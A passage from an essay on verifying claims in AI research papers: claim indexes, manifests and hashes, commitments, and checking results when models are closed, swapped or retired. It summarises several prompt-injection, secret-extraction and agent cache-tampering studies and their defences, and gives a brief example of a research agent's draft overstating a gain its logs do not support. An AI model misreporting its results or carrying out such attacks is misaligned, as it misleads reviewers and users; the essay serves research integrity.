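That rule would still have been too lenient for C9. The notebook analyses stored data, so it should return the same count every time. If it returns 16 posts too many, the paper and the files probably come from different versions of the analysis. The error matters little here, since both counts are 2.9% of the 1,046,052 posts. But a reviewer can't know in advance that the cause is harmless, so the tolerance for a recomputed count should be zero, and any difference should be explained, even if the result is a one-line correction. Jallow and Bugiel corrected both numbers in an extended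 version of the paper.

C18 is also difficult because it contains no number, only the claim that violations rose in every category and that some rankings changed. A count of 874 might still be a rise, depending on the earlier figure, so the claim could still be true despite a large numerical error. The tolerance for such a claim should describe the pattern that has to hold, for example "higher than in the original study in every category".

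Authors should copy the expected value, with its units, from the script's output. Claim C16 in the same record lists a p-value that changed from 0.9 to 6.2. A p-value is a probability and can't exceed 1, so the second figure must be an error, perhaps a lost exponent. A reviewer can't tell from the record what number the script should print.

### What other indexes contain

Three papers from 2026 on the security and reliability of language model agents each take a different approach to the index.

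*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) studies guardrails that block an agent's action when outside text seems to have caused it. An appendix with seven entries maps the paper's tables and figures to frozen evidence and to deterministic checks, which are scripts that give the same output every time. A fuller map in the artifact adds the commands. Reviewers can check every reported statistic without an account or a new model call.

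One index entry covers a test of whether any cut-off on a guardrail's score would separate authorised from unauthorised actions. The researchers saved the result for every cut-off they tried, 386 for each of two scoring models. These were the 192 distinct score values, the 191 gaps between neighbouring values, both extremes and zero, so a checker can count the rows to see whether any are missing.

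Ahad and colleagues also list, in a separate table, what counts as one independent case in each study and the scope of its evidence. For example, the paper's 390 regenerated replies are five repeats of each of 78 cases. An index row should include this information too, because a checker who counts 390 lines in a file may otherwise conclude that the sample has 390 independent cases.

*Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines whether an agent's safety rules survive when its software shortens a long history to fit the model's limits. Its traceability map, which links claims to evidence, is a file in the artifact, and a second map covers the tables on space limits and overload. Reviewers can check the data files for those tables with one read-only command. A separate file has no page limit, and the author can correct it without changing the PDF, but people who have only the paper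 can't see which evidence supports a claim.

The artifact also uses some older terms. Its files use "aliasing" for what the paper calls "semantic weakening", where a rule survives only in a softened form. Santos-Grueiro gives the translation in an appendix. Under the secartifacts checklist, authors should use the same terms in the paper and the artifact. Where that is no longer practical, the index row is the best place for the translation.

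The most ambitious index, in *TOKI* (Wang, 2026), covers 16 claims about a system that decides which fact an agent should keep when two facts in its memory conflict. Besides the place in the paper, the evidence and the command, each row lists an objection a reviewer might raise, the strongest conclusion the evidence allows, and a limit on its scope.

The row on Wang's memory component shows why this helps. The system answered 54.0% of 1,444 questions correctly with the component and 4.8% without it. According to the row, this comparison is within one system and covers only the answerable categories of questions, so it does not show that TOKI beats other memory systems. For the objection "Single-process measurement only", another row limits the conclusion to a single process on one machine.

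Wang's extra columns help reviewers judge whether a paper claims too much, which deterministic checks can't do. A script can confirm the 54.0% and 4.8% figures even when the paper's conclusions go beyond what those figures support. Authors choose which objections to answer in the columns and may prefer easy ones, but a written limit still gives reviewers something definite to dispute. The map has no columns for tolerance, running time or hardware, so a good index would combine it with the kind of checks that Ahad and colleagues provide.

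### How an index goes wrong

Authors decide which claims get a row, so an index can be correct in every row and still leave out the claims that most need checking. The seven-entry map in *Influence Is Not Authority* has no entry for one result in the paper's abstract. When a monitor was switched on, the attack success rate fell from 16% to 0%, and the agent's task completion rate fell from 60% to 28%. The fuller map in the artifact may cover this result, but a reader of the paper would not know where to look.

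Ideally, a claim-to-artifact index includes every number in the paper. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026), on whether a technique for speeding up models affects their safety, comes with a file that maps each numeric claim to a source line. That takes more work than most authors will want to do. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), on models that grade other models, has a table that maps whole classes of claims to the script and random seed behind them. This is quicker to write, but a reviewer has to work out which class a sentence belongs to. At a minimum, every number in the abstract should have a row, and a reviewer can check in a few minutes whether it does.

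A second weakness, which is harder to spot, is that a row may lead to a final table instead of the raw results. Suppose the row for the claim about M points to a spreadsheet with the line "successes: 40", and the script turns that line into a percentage. The command runs and gives 40%, but this checks only the division. If the authors had counted refusals as successes, no one could tell from the spreadsheet. The row should lead to the saved replies so that the script scores them again.

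For *When Binaries Talk Back* (2026), a paper on how to mislead language models that analyse compiled software, one offline command rescores 528 saved model replies, turns them into 2,064 outcomes and repeats the analysis. Reviewers could therefore find a mistake in the scoring.

Authors can often offer this depth for only part of a paper. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) has two main studies. For one, the package contains 1,800 recorded outcomes, so a checker can repeat the statistics but can't see how the outcomes arose. For the other study's primary experiment, the package contains the original replies, including nine that the software could not interpret, so a checker can repeat the scoring from the start. The paper discloses this difference. Without such a note, two rows in the index could look equally well supported even though their evidence is very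 different.

An artifact may omit files that exceed an upload limit. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026), which tests whether models treat the same number alike in different notations, leaves out the complete transcripts of its five full runs for this reason. Readers can recompute the results from the stored evaluation of each reply, but they have to ask the author for the replies.

Authors should record such gaps in the limits field. For example, when Brito and Baquero replayed their recorded runs, their integrity check accepted all 774 honest caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. But the older attack runs had stored only descriptions of the caches, not their full contents, so the replay can't prove that the check would detect a small change inside a cache. The evidence for that comes from separate tests of the code. Brito and Baquero explain this in the text, but an index row that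 gave only "295 of 295" would omit it.

### Keeping the index up to date

Authors usually revise a paper many times after they first write the index. Rerunning an experiment, dropping a faulty record or rounding a figure differently can make rows in the index wrong. Conference schedules make this more likely. USENIX freezes the anonymous files soon after submission, so the index in those files matches only the submitted paper, and authors need a new one for the published version.

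An index can still contain inconsistencies after a committee has approved it. In the Zenodo record for the Stack Overflow study, the list of claims places C17 and C18 on page 13, but the instructions for their experiment place them on page 12. The instructions for C9 name the notebook `main.ipynb`, but the note about the mismatch names `DICOS.ipynb`. The list now gives 30,359 posts for C9, although reviewers expected 30,343. Anyone comparing the record with the original conference paper will have to work out which one changed.

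Files can also go missing. *Pre-carved Niches* (2026), a study of how language models develop early in training, states that its reports refer to several audit files missing from the project directory. It names them, which is far better than leaving readers to discover the dead references. A short script that tries to open every file in the index would find such gaps before submission.

The best way to keep a paper's printed numbers consistent with its data is to generate them automatically instead of typing them by hand. For *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, a script recalculates counts, totals and control statistics and writes them out as LaTeX macros, placeholders that the typesetting program replaces with the current values. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* has a command that regenerates its reports from the frozen records and rebuilds the PDF.

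Macros update the numbers in a paper but not the words around them. If a rerun moves a success rate from 52% to 47%, the macro will print 47% in a sentence that still begins "More than half". The authors need to reread every sentence whose value has changed, and they can use the index to find those sentences.

*Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* comes with a program that reads selected printed values in the manuscript's source and compares them with the results. The public package doesn't include the manuscript, so this check is mainly useful to the authors. It would also help reviewers if authors added the source, or at least a file of the sentences that contain claims.

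Some authors prevent stale rows by controlling when a number may enter the paper. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), on how to measure the consistency of a model's decisions, has a claims ledger with a status for each row. A result may appear in the text only after its row is marked "computed", meaning it comes from a finished run. The paper also refers to one fixed version of the repository, so later code changes can't silently alter what a row means. This may be the easiest method for a small team, since it needs no special software.

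### Claims as machine-readable records

All of these indexes are for people to read. Two proposals from 2026 would turn each claim into a structured record that software can search and check.

An AI agent that runs experiments and writes up the results can log hundreds of steps without recording which measurement supports which sentence. *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which each claim has its own identifier and refers to its evidence. The claim can also specify the field the agent read, the value it took and the comparison it made. A program or a person then attaches a verdict, such as supported, contradicted or in need of human review.

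In one worked example, an agent's draft credits a new method with a gain of 4.2 percentage points in accuracy, while the log shows a smaller gain or none. The claim's record links to the relevant row of the log. A checking program compares the two values and stores the verdict "unsupported" with both numbers. A reviewer can then ask for all unsupported claims in the final draft and ignore the rest of the log. If the agent later corrects the sentence, the old claim and its verdict stay on record.

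*Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (Tiltack, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol, PAC-2026, to address stale records. For example, if someone changes the meaning of a sentence after a co-author approves it, the evidence, analysis and approval are genuine but belong to the earlier version. Under PAC-2026, authors may publish only if all six conditions hold for the exact version in question. These conditions cover the evidence, the runs and files, the disclosure of what the authors measured, human approval, the page that readers see, and later corrections. Approval doesn't carry over to a version with a different meaning.

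For the claim about M, changing "40 of 100 attempts" to "40% of attacks" after approval would then require a new approval, because the two phrases mean different things if the authors made several attempts with each attack.

Keeping strict records also takes work, because the authors or their software must maintain a link for every claim through every draft. Even a correct link doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. Tiltack and colleagues cite a study in which an automatic checker in commercial use accepted 291 of 302 answers labeled "unsupported". A simpler method that compared answers directly with the evidence accepted only 41 of them, but it also rejected more of the supported answers.

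Neither proposal comes with evidence that it helps reviewers. Yin and colleagues argue from audit scenarios and the constructed example. Tiltack and colleagues tested their rules on formal models with 110,764 distinct safe states, and 76 deliberately unsafe configurations produced the expected failures. This is evidence that the rules are consistent and catch the faults they were designed for. The researchers say that independent tests of conformance and evaluation in the field "remain open". They also describe a similar scheme, SIP-RC, whose developers have checked selected mechanisms but have not yet done their planned comparison of the whole scheme.

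A small trial could be useful. Researchers could plant errors in a package, give one group of reviewers an ordinary index and another group machine-readable records, and compare how many errors each group finds and how long each takes.

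## What do a reproduction manifest and its hashes prove?

An index row directs a checker to a file, but authors can change a file without changing its name. The reproduction manifest therefore records how the authors produced each file and lists a hash of its contents, so anyone can detect a later change. Matching hashes prove only that the files have not changed since the hashes were recorded, so a package can match its manifest even if the paper's claim is false.

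### What goes into a manifest

Brito and Baquero use a script to generate their reproduction manifest as the last step of their experiments. It lists the command lines, model and dataset settings, file paths, hashes and hardware. The commands cover everything from preparing the test records to computing the final metrics.

The manifest's hardware details correct a misleading entry in the result files for the main runs. Those files list the processor as `cuda:0`, and since CUDA is Nvidia's software, a reader would assume an Nvidia card. According to the manifest, the runs used AMD's ROCm software, which the programming library PyTorch exposes under CUDA's name. The manifest also records that the full runs on a second benchmark, HotPotQA, did use an Nvidia card, on a remote machine.

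For the main benchmark, the package contains the raw file that Brito and Baquero downloaded on 6 June 2026, with its revision and hash. If the benchmark's owner later corrects a question, the new version will have a different hash, so anyone who downloads it can tell that the benchmark has changed.

The manifest omits secrets. The record of the software environment shows whether an access token for the download site was present, which helps someone trying to repeat the run, but it doesn't contain the token.

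An entry for the run behind the claim about M might look like this. All values are invented, and the hashes are shortened.

```json
{
  "run": "m-attack-01",
  "supports_claims": ["C1"],
  "command": "python run_attack.py --config configs/m.json",
  "code_commit": "3f9c2ab",
  "model_requested": "M-2026-09-14",
  "model_served": {"M-2026-09-14": 100},
  "settings": {"temperature": 0.7, "max_output_tokens": 1024},
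  "attempts": 100,
  "started": "2026-10-02T09:14:00Z",
  "environment": {"os": "Ubuntu 24.04", "python": "3.12.4"},
  "inputs": {
    "data/prompts.jsonl": "sha256:8c1f...e07a",
    "data/mailbox.json": "sha256:51d0...9b3c"
  },
  "outputs": {
    "runs/m-attack-01/replies.jsonl": "sha256:e4a7...12f8"
  },
  "access_key": "required, not stored"
}
```

The entry has two model fields because authors don't always get the version they ask for. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured whether different safety checks on agents' actions fail on the same cases. Yang requested one judge model as `claude-opus-5`, but `claude-opus-4-8` answered in 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those 50, the only trace of the switch was the served model's name, which Yang had saved with every call. A manifest with a single model name would have been wrong for 45% of the batches. Yang also used older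 verdicts from another judge, with no version, date or temperature on record, so nobody can check whether that model was switched too.

Authors can use existing formats and tools for the manifest. Yin and colleagues point to RO-Crate, a standard for packaging research files with their descriptions, and PROV-O, a vocabulary for recording which file came from which. They also suggest building on git, the version-control program, which identifies saved versions by their hashes. Many git repositories still use SHA-1, an older hash function for which researchers published two different files with the same hash in 2017. A manifest should therefore list SHA-256 hashes as well as the git version.

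### How a hash identifies a file

SHA-256, a hash function that NIST published as a standard, turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The function pads the file, cuts it into 512-bit blocks and mixes each block in turn into a 256-bit running value, using 64 rounds of shifting, adding and combining per block. The running value after the last block is the hash. The same bytes give the same hash on any computer, and checking it requires no key or account.

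Suppose a file stores one verdict as a single character, 0 for failure or 1 for success. The two characters differ by only one bit, but the file's hash begins with `5feceb66` for 0 and `6b86b273` for 1.

Different files with the same SHA-256 hash must exist, because there are more possible files than hashes, but they are hard to find. By trial and error, it takes about 2^256 attempts to find a file that matches a given hash, and about 2^128 to find any two files that share one. At a billion attempts a second, finding such a pair would take about 10^22 years. Nobody has published one.

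A checker verifies a package in four steps:

1. Compute the hash of every file in the archive. A standard command does this for a whole folder.
2. Compare each result with the manifest, and note any file that is missing or that the manifest doesn't list.
3. Compute the hash of the manifest itself.
4. Compare it with the value that the authors published in the paper or in a dated deposit.

The last two steps are necessary because an author who edits a log can also replace its hash in the manifest, and steps 1 and 2 would then succeed. But replacing it changes the manifest's own hash, which would no longer match the one the author had already published somewhere they can't alter.

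A manifest can't contain its own hash. It also can't contain the hash of a paper's final PDF if that PDF prints the manifest's hash, because each hash would depend on the other. The hash ledger for *Pre-carved Niches* includes the paper's PDFs, so a hash of that ledger would have to appear outside the paper, for example in a deposit's description.

Printing the manifest's hash in the paper also gives authors less time to anonymise their files. USENIX Security allows three days after the paper deadline for anonymising and uploading files, but removing a name from a log changes the log's hash and therefore the manifest's hash. Authors who print the hash must finish anonymising before they submit the paper. If they restore anything they removed after the paper is accepted, the public copy will need a new manifest.

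### Why files need a fixed format

A hash depends on a file's bytes and not on its meaning. Many text editors add an invisible line break at the end of a file. With the line break, the hash of the one-character file for a success begins with `4355a46b` instead of `6b86b273`. JSON, a common text format for structured data, has a similar problem. These two lines mean the same to any program that reads them, but they have different hashes:

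```json
{"success": 40, "total": 100}
{"total":100,"success":40}
```

Some tools automatically change a file's bytes, and therefore its hash. Windows traditionally marks the end of a line with two characters, and Linux with one. Git can convert between them when someone downloads a repository, so someone checking hashes on Windows might find that every text file fails the check. Zip archives store the time each file was last modified, so two archives with the same contents can have different hashes.

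False alarms like these waste reviewers' time because they can't tell from a mismatch how much has changed. A stray line break changes the hash as completely as a rewritten log does.

The simplest precaution is to hash the stored files exactly as they are and switch off any automatic conversion. If software has to rebuild a record before hashing it, the authors need to define one permitted form. Anthropic does this for records of security flaws that its AI model Claude has found. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes each record as a JSON document with sorted keys, no spaces between elements and a fixed text encoding. Unknown fields are set to "null", so every record has the same fields. Authors who store measurements also need a rule for numbers, since 0.4 and 0.40 are equal but have different hashes. The published specification RFC 8785 includes such rules.

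### Checking one file without the rest

Reviewers may want to check a single transcript when the authors can't share the others or the full archive is too large to download. They can do this with an ordinary manifest by hashing the transcript, finding its line in the manifest, and then hashing the manifest. But they need the complete list of hashes, which is long when there are millions of files.

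A hash tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle devised in the late 1970s, removes the need for the complete list. With four transcripts, the authors build it like this:

- They hash each transcript, which gives *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃ and *h*₄.
- They join *h*₁ and *h*₂ and hash the result, which gives *h*₁₂. In the same way, *h*₃ and *h*₄ give *h*₃₄.
- They join *h*₁₂ and *h*₃₄ and hash the result. This last value is the root, the only one they publish.

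To check transcript 3, a reviewer receives it along with *h*₄ and *h*₁₂. The reviewer computes *h*₃ from the transcript, combines it with *h*₄ to get *h*₃₄, combines that with *h*₁₂, and compares the result with the published root. If the two match, transcript 3 was part of the original set. The reviewer can confirm this without seeing the other three transcripts.

Doubling the number of files adds only one hash to the proof. A proof for one of the 100 transcripts from M needs at most seven hashes, or 224 bytes, and one for a million files needs 20. A plain list of hashes takes 32 MB for a million files but only 3,200 bytes for 100, so most papers don't need a tree.

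### Files that the hashes don't cover

Hashes protect only the files that someone has hashed. *Pre-carved Niches* reports measurements from every step of two training runs of a small language model. According to its reproducibility statement, all of these data have SHA-256 hashes, but an appendix discloses two gaps. The full tables for 40 steps of the first run are still on the training server, outside the project directory and the ledger, and the audit files mentioned earlier are missing.

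If someone edited the tables on the server today, every check of the ledger would still succeed. The researchers can copy and hash the tables so that later changes can be detected, but the new hashes can't show that the tables are the same as when training ended. This gap affects one of the only two runs that support the claims about how training unfolds. The researchers can't hash the missing audit files unless they find them.

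Brito and Baquero report a different kind of gap in the test of their defence. The defence uses a second manifest, separate from the reproduction manifest. This second manifest accompanies each cache (the internal state one agent passes to another) while the system is running. It names the sending agent, the session and the model, and contains a hash of the agent's visible message, a description of the cache and a SHA-256 hash of the cache's contents.

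The sender protects this manifest with an HMAC, a value computed like a hash but with a secret key. The coordinator has the same key, repeats the calculation and rejects the cache if the values differ. An attacker who alters a cache in transit could compute a new ordinary hash but can't produce the right HMAC without the key. However, an attacker who controls the sending agent can attach a valid HMAC to a harmful cache, so the defence doesn't help in that case.

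The two manifests have different uses:

| | Reproduction manifest | Keyed manifest |
|---|---|---|
| What it describes | Finished experiments | One cache on its way between agents |
| Who can check it | Anyone | Only holders of the secret key |
| What a mismatch means | The archive differs from the one the authors listed | Someone changed the cache on the way, or used the wrong key or session |

The gap is in the replay test described earlier, in which the defence correctly sorted every honest and altered cache. The older attack runs had saved only metadata about each cache, so the replay could check only that metadata and each record's label (clean or altered).

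Separate tests on actual caches provide evidence that the defence detects changes in the bytes. The code accepted the original and rejected a version with one changed value, a version scaled up eightfold and a version with its signs reversed. It also rejected a wrong session and a wrong key.

Storage may have been a reason for saving so little. The caches take up about 279 MB per test question, so one run of 65 questions produces about 18 GB. Hashes would have added only 32 bytes per cache, but a program has to compute them while the data still exist.

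### What a match can't show

If all the files for the claim about M match the manifest, and the manifest matches the hash in the paper, the checker has the same bytes that the authors had when they published that hash. Several questions remain, and each needs a different tool.

| Open question | Tool | What the tool can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| When did the files exist? | Trusted timestamp | That the files are much older than the timestamp |
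| Who vouches for them? | Digital signature | That the signer is mistaken or dishonest |
| Did the authors leave out any runs? | Preregistration | Secret runs before the registration or alongside the registered ones |
| Did the replies come from M? | Signed or attested model outputs | That the authors kept only the replies they liked |
| Is the analysis right? | Recomputing, reading the code, replicating | An error that the checkers miss too |

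To get a trusted timestamp, the authors send the hash to an independent service, which adds the date, signs both and returns them. The service never receives the files, so this also works for confidential material. A deposit on Zenodo provides similar evidence, because the archive, rather than the author, records the date.

A date from the author's own records is much weaker evidence. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public ledger of hashes for the security flaws its models have found. Each entry has a "date committed", which the company warns can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. However, every dated snapshot of the dashboard has a hash of the entire underlying record, so a reader who saved an old snapshot could show that an entry already existed at that time.

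The authors can digitally sign the manifest's hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An HMAC wouldn't work here, because anyone who can check it can also forge it. A signature is most useful when readers get the files from another site and want to know whether the authors approved them. It could reveal who the authors are during double-blind review, so they should sign only the public release.

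Left-out runs are harder to detect. If researchers tried the attack 200 times and kept only 100 transcripts, including all 40 successes, they would report a success rate of 40% when the true rate was 20%, and every hash would still match. A preregistration is a dated plan, published before the experiment, that fixes the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the analysis. It can't prevent secret trials, but readers can see if the researchers planned 200 attempts and reported 100.

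Researchers can have legitimate reasons to depart from a plan. The unexpected model version in Yang's study forced Yang to change an analysis rule declared in advance. Yang reports the change and lists the conclusions withdrawn during the analysis. Because both the plan and the departures are on record, readers can judge whether the new rule was reasonable.

Researchers can also hash a plan before they carry it out. *Pre-carved Niches* does this for a follow-up experiment with 22 tasks. Once the results are out, readers can use the hash to check whether the plan changed, provided they have reliable evidence that the hash is older than the first run.

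No cryptographic tool can show whether the analysis is right. A script that counts refusals as successes still has a valid hash. The manifest helps only indirectly, by ensuring that everyone looking for the mistake reads the same script.

### Can a provider prove which model replied?

Authors compute the hash of a reply after they receive it, so the hash can't show where the text came from. Dishonest authors could have written all 100 replies attributed to M themselves. Honest authors may also be wrong about the source. *AEX* (2026) cites an audit that found 17 unofficial "shadow" services in 187 papers. These services claim to be compatible with official model interfaces.

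*AEX* proposes that providers attach to each reply evidence linking it to the request as the client sent it. This would be useful even with an official service, because software between the client and the model may rewrite prompts, add instructions or remove parts of the output. For streamed replies, the evidence would also cover the order and number of the pieces, so nobody could drop one unnoticed.

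If the company that runs M signed its replies in this way, readers could rule out invented transcripts. They still couldn't be sure that M had produced the replies, because a provider can sign the output of a cheaper model. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists substitutions that would save a provider money, including a smaller model, lower numerical precision, skipped layers, a shortened context and a stored answer to a similar question. If a provider makes these substitutions only occasionally, clients can't recognise them from the text alone.

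To detect them, the client needs a proof about the computation itself. The design in *FlashProve-Next* is meant to let anyone check such a proof on an ordinary processor, without learning the model's weights or structure. The proof shows that the provider has a valid record of the computation, but it doesn't show which machine performed it. A provider could produce the record afterwards, but this would take at least as much computation as running the right model.

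Speed has been the main obstacle. In *TensorCommitments* (February 2026), Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues judged that existing cryptographic methods were too slow for large language models and that the faster alternatives required the client to own a powerful graphics processor. Their method uses a variant of the hash tree. On LLaMA2, a model family from 2023, it adds 0.97% to the provider's running time, and the client's check takes 0.12% of that time.

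In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the provider commits to the whole computation and then proves only a random sample of the model's layers, which reduces the work. A small sample can be enough to catch repeated cheating. In a simplified example, a model has 80 layers, the provider cheats in one, and the client checks eight at random, so the client catches the cheat 10% of the time. If the provider cheats this way on 100 replies and the client draws a new sample each time, the chance that the provider escapes every check is 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. A provider that cheats on only one of the 100 replies would escape 90% of the time.

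The experiments range from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to a model with 70 billion parameters. Both researchers work for TrueOpen, which funded the study and intends to use the protocol in its network. They published the raw logs and data tables, but not the modified software that ran the models, because they hadn't settled whether they were allowed to redistribute it. Readers can recompute the results from the logs but can't repeat the experiments with the same code.

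All four are research proposals from 2026, and authors who use a commercial model shouldn't expect proof of this kind yet. In November, *FlashProve-Next* still described what runs behind a provider's interface as invisible to the client. (In another approach, a secure processor signs a statement of the software it has loaded.) For now, authors can save the served model's name and the provider's identifier for each request. These records aren't proof, but the provider could check the identifiers against its logs if a dispute arose.

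For an open-weight model, which anyone can download, the manifest can include hashes of the weight files. The hashes don't prove that the authors used those weights, but a sceptic can run the same weights and compare the replies with the reported ones.

### Committing to evidence that must stay secret

Authors sometimes need to withhold a file and show later that they haven't altered it. They can publish a commitment, which is a hash computed from the file and, usually, a secret random value. Without the random value, an outsider could guess the file's contents and confirm the guess by hashing it.

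For example, an attacker can recover a phone number from its hash without breaking or reversing the hash function. There are ten billion possible ten-digit numbers, so a computer that calculates a billion hashes a second can hash all of them in about ten seconds and find the one that matches.

Evidence from language model studies is often just as easy to guess. A verdict has two possible values, a vulnerable product may come from a short list, and an attack prompt may come from a public benchmark. Authors should therefore draw a random value *r* of 256 bits for each withheld file *m* and publish

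commitment = SHA-256(*r* followed by *m*).

Someone who suspects that *m* is a particular prompt now also has to guess *r*, which has 2^256 possible values. Publishing *r* at the start would remove this protection, because an attacker could include it in every guess. The authors open the commitment by releasing *r* and *m* so that anyone can repeat the calculation, which means they can never open it if they lose *r*.

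The researchers making the claim about M could commit to each of the 40 successful transcripts separately. If a reviewer doubts transcript 17, the researchers can reveal that one and keep the other 39 secret. The same precaution applies to a hash tree, because the extra hashes in a proof could otherwise reveal the contents of short or predictable files.

Anthropic used commitments in April 2026, when it reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that publishing the details would be irresponsible because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched. For the undisclosed flaws and exploits mentioned in the report, they published SHA-3-224 hashes of the documents describing them.

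They promised to replace each hash with a link to its document within 90 plus 45 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. A reader can then hash the document and compare the result with the original hash, but will need a saved copy of the April page because the link will have replaced that hash.

Such a hash shows that Carlini and colleagues had certain files at the time, but they note in a footnote that the files "could be empty". Until they reveal the files, outsiders have to trust them that the files describe a real flaw.

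Anthropic has since extended the practice to its ledger, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026. At first, an entry shows only a hash and a date. When the disclosure period ends, the company publishes the hashed record, and anyone can download it, compute its SHA-3-512 hash and compare the result with the hash in the ledger. The record includes the severity that Claude and an outside security firm had assigned when the company computed the hash. If the firm later changes its rating, readers can see both the original and the new rating.

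The fields that Anthropic lists for these records don't include a secret random value. In practice, a long technical description and the hash of a demonstration file are very hard to guess. But some fields may be empty when the company computes the hash, so how well a record is protected from guessing depends on how much detail it contains. A random field would protect every record equally and would take almost no effort to add.

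Someone can also open commitments selectively, for example by committing to ten contradictory predictions and later opening only the correct one. The best protection is a public list from which nobody can remove entries, so that readers can count the commitments that were never opened. Anthropic promises never to remove a hash from its ledger. If it edits a record, it marks the old hash as withdrawn and gives the new version its own entry. It also marks hashes as withdrawn for other reasons, such as when it retracts a finding or the flaw was already known. If it withdraws a hash before revealing the finding, the entry shows only the hash, its date and the withdrawn mark. Readers can count such entries but can't tell why the company withdrew them or what the records contained.

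A commitment also doesn't force anyone to reveal the evidence on time. About three weeks after the ledger appeared, Garrity, of the security firm VulnCheck, counted ten findings that had passed Anthropic's 90-day limit without being revealed (*Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*). Garrity also noted that Anthropic's policy allows extensions and other exceptions, which makes the real deadline hard to determine. Authors who commit to withheld evidence should state a date or event that will trigger its release, so that readers can tell when it is overdue.

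## How can a result be checked when the model is closed or keeps changing?

Authors who freeze every file behind a claim still can't freeze a model that runs on someone else's computers. The company behind M may update or withdraw it during review. Even if M stays the same, a second run may produce different replies. A checker who gets 33 successes instead of 40 therefore has to work out whether the authors made a mistake, M has changed, or the difference is due to chance.

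### How much the version matters

Many papers don't identify their model well enough for anyone to run it again. Evertz and colleagues searched eight leading security and software engineering conferences from 2023 and 2024 and found 72 papers in which a language model was essential to the method. They checked each paper for nine pitfalls, such as test data that the model may have seen in training. Two of the fifteen reviewers judged each paper independently, and a larger group settled any disagreements the two couldn't resolve by discussion. Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the papers' authors had discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls the reviewers found.

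The most common pitfall was model ambiguity, where a paper omits details about the model, such as its snapshot. It was fully present in 53 of the 72 papers and partly present in another nine, and none of their authors mentioned it. The sample ends in 2024, so reporting may have improved since.

Evertz and colleagues tested whether such omissions matter by repeating a published experiment on detecting hateful posts, in which the model was identified only as GPT-4. They found that `gpt-4-0613` caught 82% of the hateful posts, `gpt-4-0125-preview` caught 41%, and GPT-4.1 caught 62%. However, 96% of the posts flagged by `gpt-4-0125-preview` were hateful, compared with 87% for `gpt-4-0613`. The newer versions applied a stricter definition of hate. For example, GPT-4.1 classified one crude insult as toxic rather than hateful.

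The experiment mainly shows how imprecise a name like "GPT-4" is. The three models aren't really states of one product, since GPT-4.1 has its own name and the paper elsewhere lists `gpt-4-0125-preview` under GPT-4 Turbo.

Their other experiment compares snapshots more strictly. The researchers gave each model a secret key, told it to keep the key confidential, and made 1,000 attempts to extract it with 16 types of attack. The attacks extracted the key from one snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo in 4.6% of attempts and from the next in 16.1%, a difference far too large to be due to chance. For two snapshots of GPT-4, the rates were 9.6% and 8.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

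Open-weight models also vary because people often quantise them, which means storing the weights with fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. The researchers tested CodeLlama 7B as packaged by two suppliers, Ollama and TheBloke. At 4 bits, attacks succeeded 15% of the time on Ollama's version and 58% on TheBloke's, although the unquantised versions had nearly equal rates (18% and 19%). Authors should therefore name the exact file they used, because "CodeLlama 7B, 4-bit" could refer to either version.

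Readers cannot use a simple rule to correct for a missing quantisation level either, because its effect differs between models. With the versions from Ollama, CodeLlama was at its most vulnerable at 2 bits, with a rate of 70%, while Llama 2 was at its least vulnerable at that level, with a rate of 1.6%.

### Aliases, substitutions and retirements

A product name is often an alias, which the provider can point to a different version at any time. Yang sent 1,638 requests to `deepseek-chat`, and `deepseek-v4-flash` answered all of them. Yang knows this only because the service returned that model's name and the software saved it. If DeepSeek later points the alias to another model, a record that contains only `deepseek-chat` will no longer identify the model that answered.

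A model substitution can also distort comparisons within a study. In Yang's study, an older Claude version answered 50 of one judge's batches, nearly half, and only 12 of those 50 followed a refusal. The older version judged 79% of the harmful actions in one of the three test sets but only 32% in another. Without a record of which model answered each call, Yang might have mistaken a difference between models for a difference between test sets.

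Companies that resell access to a model can also replace it with another. Make, which sells software that links online services into automated workflows, told customers in *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026* that workflows using several GPT-4 versions would continue on GPT-4.1 after OpenAI shut those versions down. The menu might still show the old name. A researcher who tested "GPT-4" through such a workflow in April would have tested GPT-4.1.

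Model retirements, at least, are announced with a date. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave 26 March 2026 as the shutdown date for `gpt-4-0314` and `gpt-4-0125-preview`. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* gave 23 October for `gpt-4-0613` and `gpt-3.5-turbo-0125`. A fifth snapshot, `gpt-4-1106-preview`, is on both lists. These five are half of the ten OpenAI snapshots in the secret-key experiment, and they include both versions behind the drop from 82% to 41% in the test on hateful posts. Within a year of the paper's publication, the schedule had ruled out rerunning that comparison through OpenAI's standard interface.

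Authors can often find out in advance that a model will be retired. OpenAI labels a model "deprecated" once it has announced the retirement, and the model keeps working until the shutdown date. Anyone who starts a study on a deprecated model therefore knows when others will no longer be able to rerun it, and should save more evidence if that date is close.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

A model can also become unavailable without notice. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from using both, as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports. Anthropic couldn't check customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone and left its other models available.

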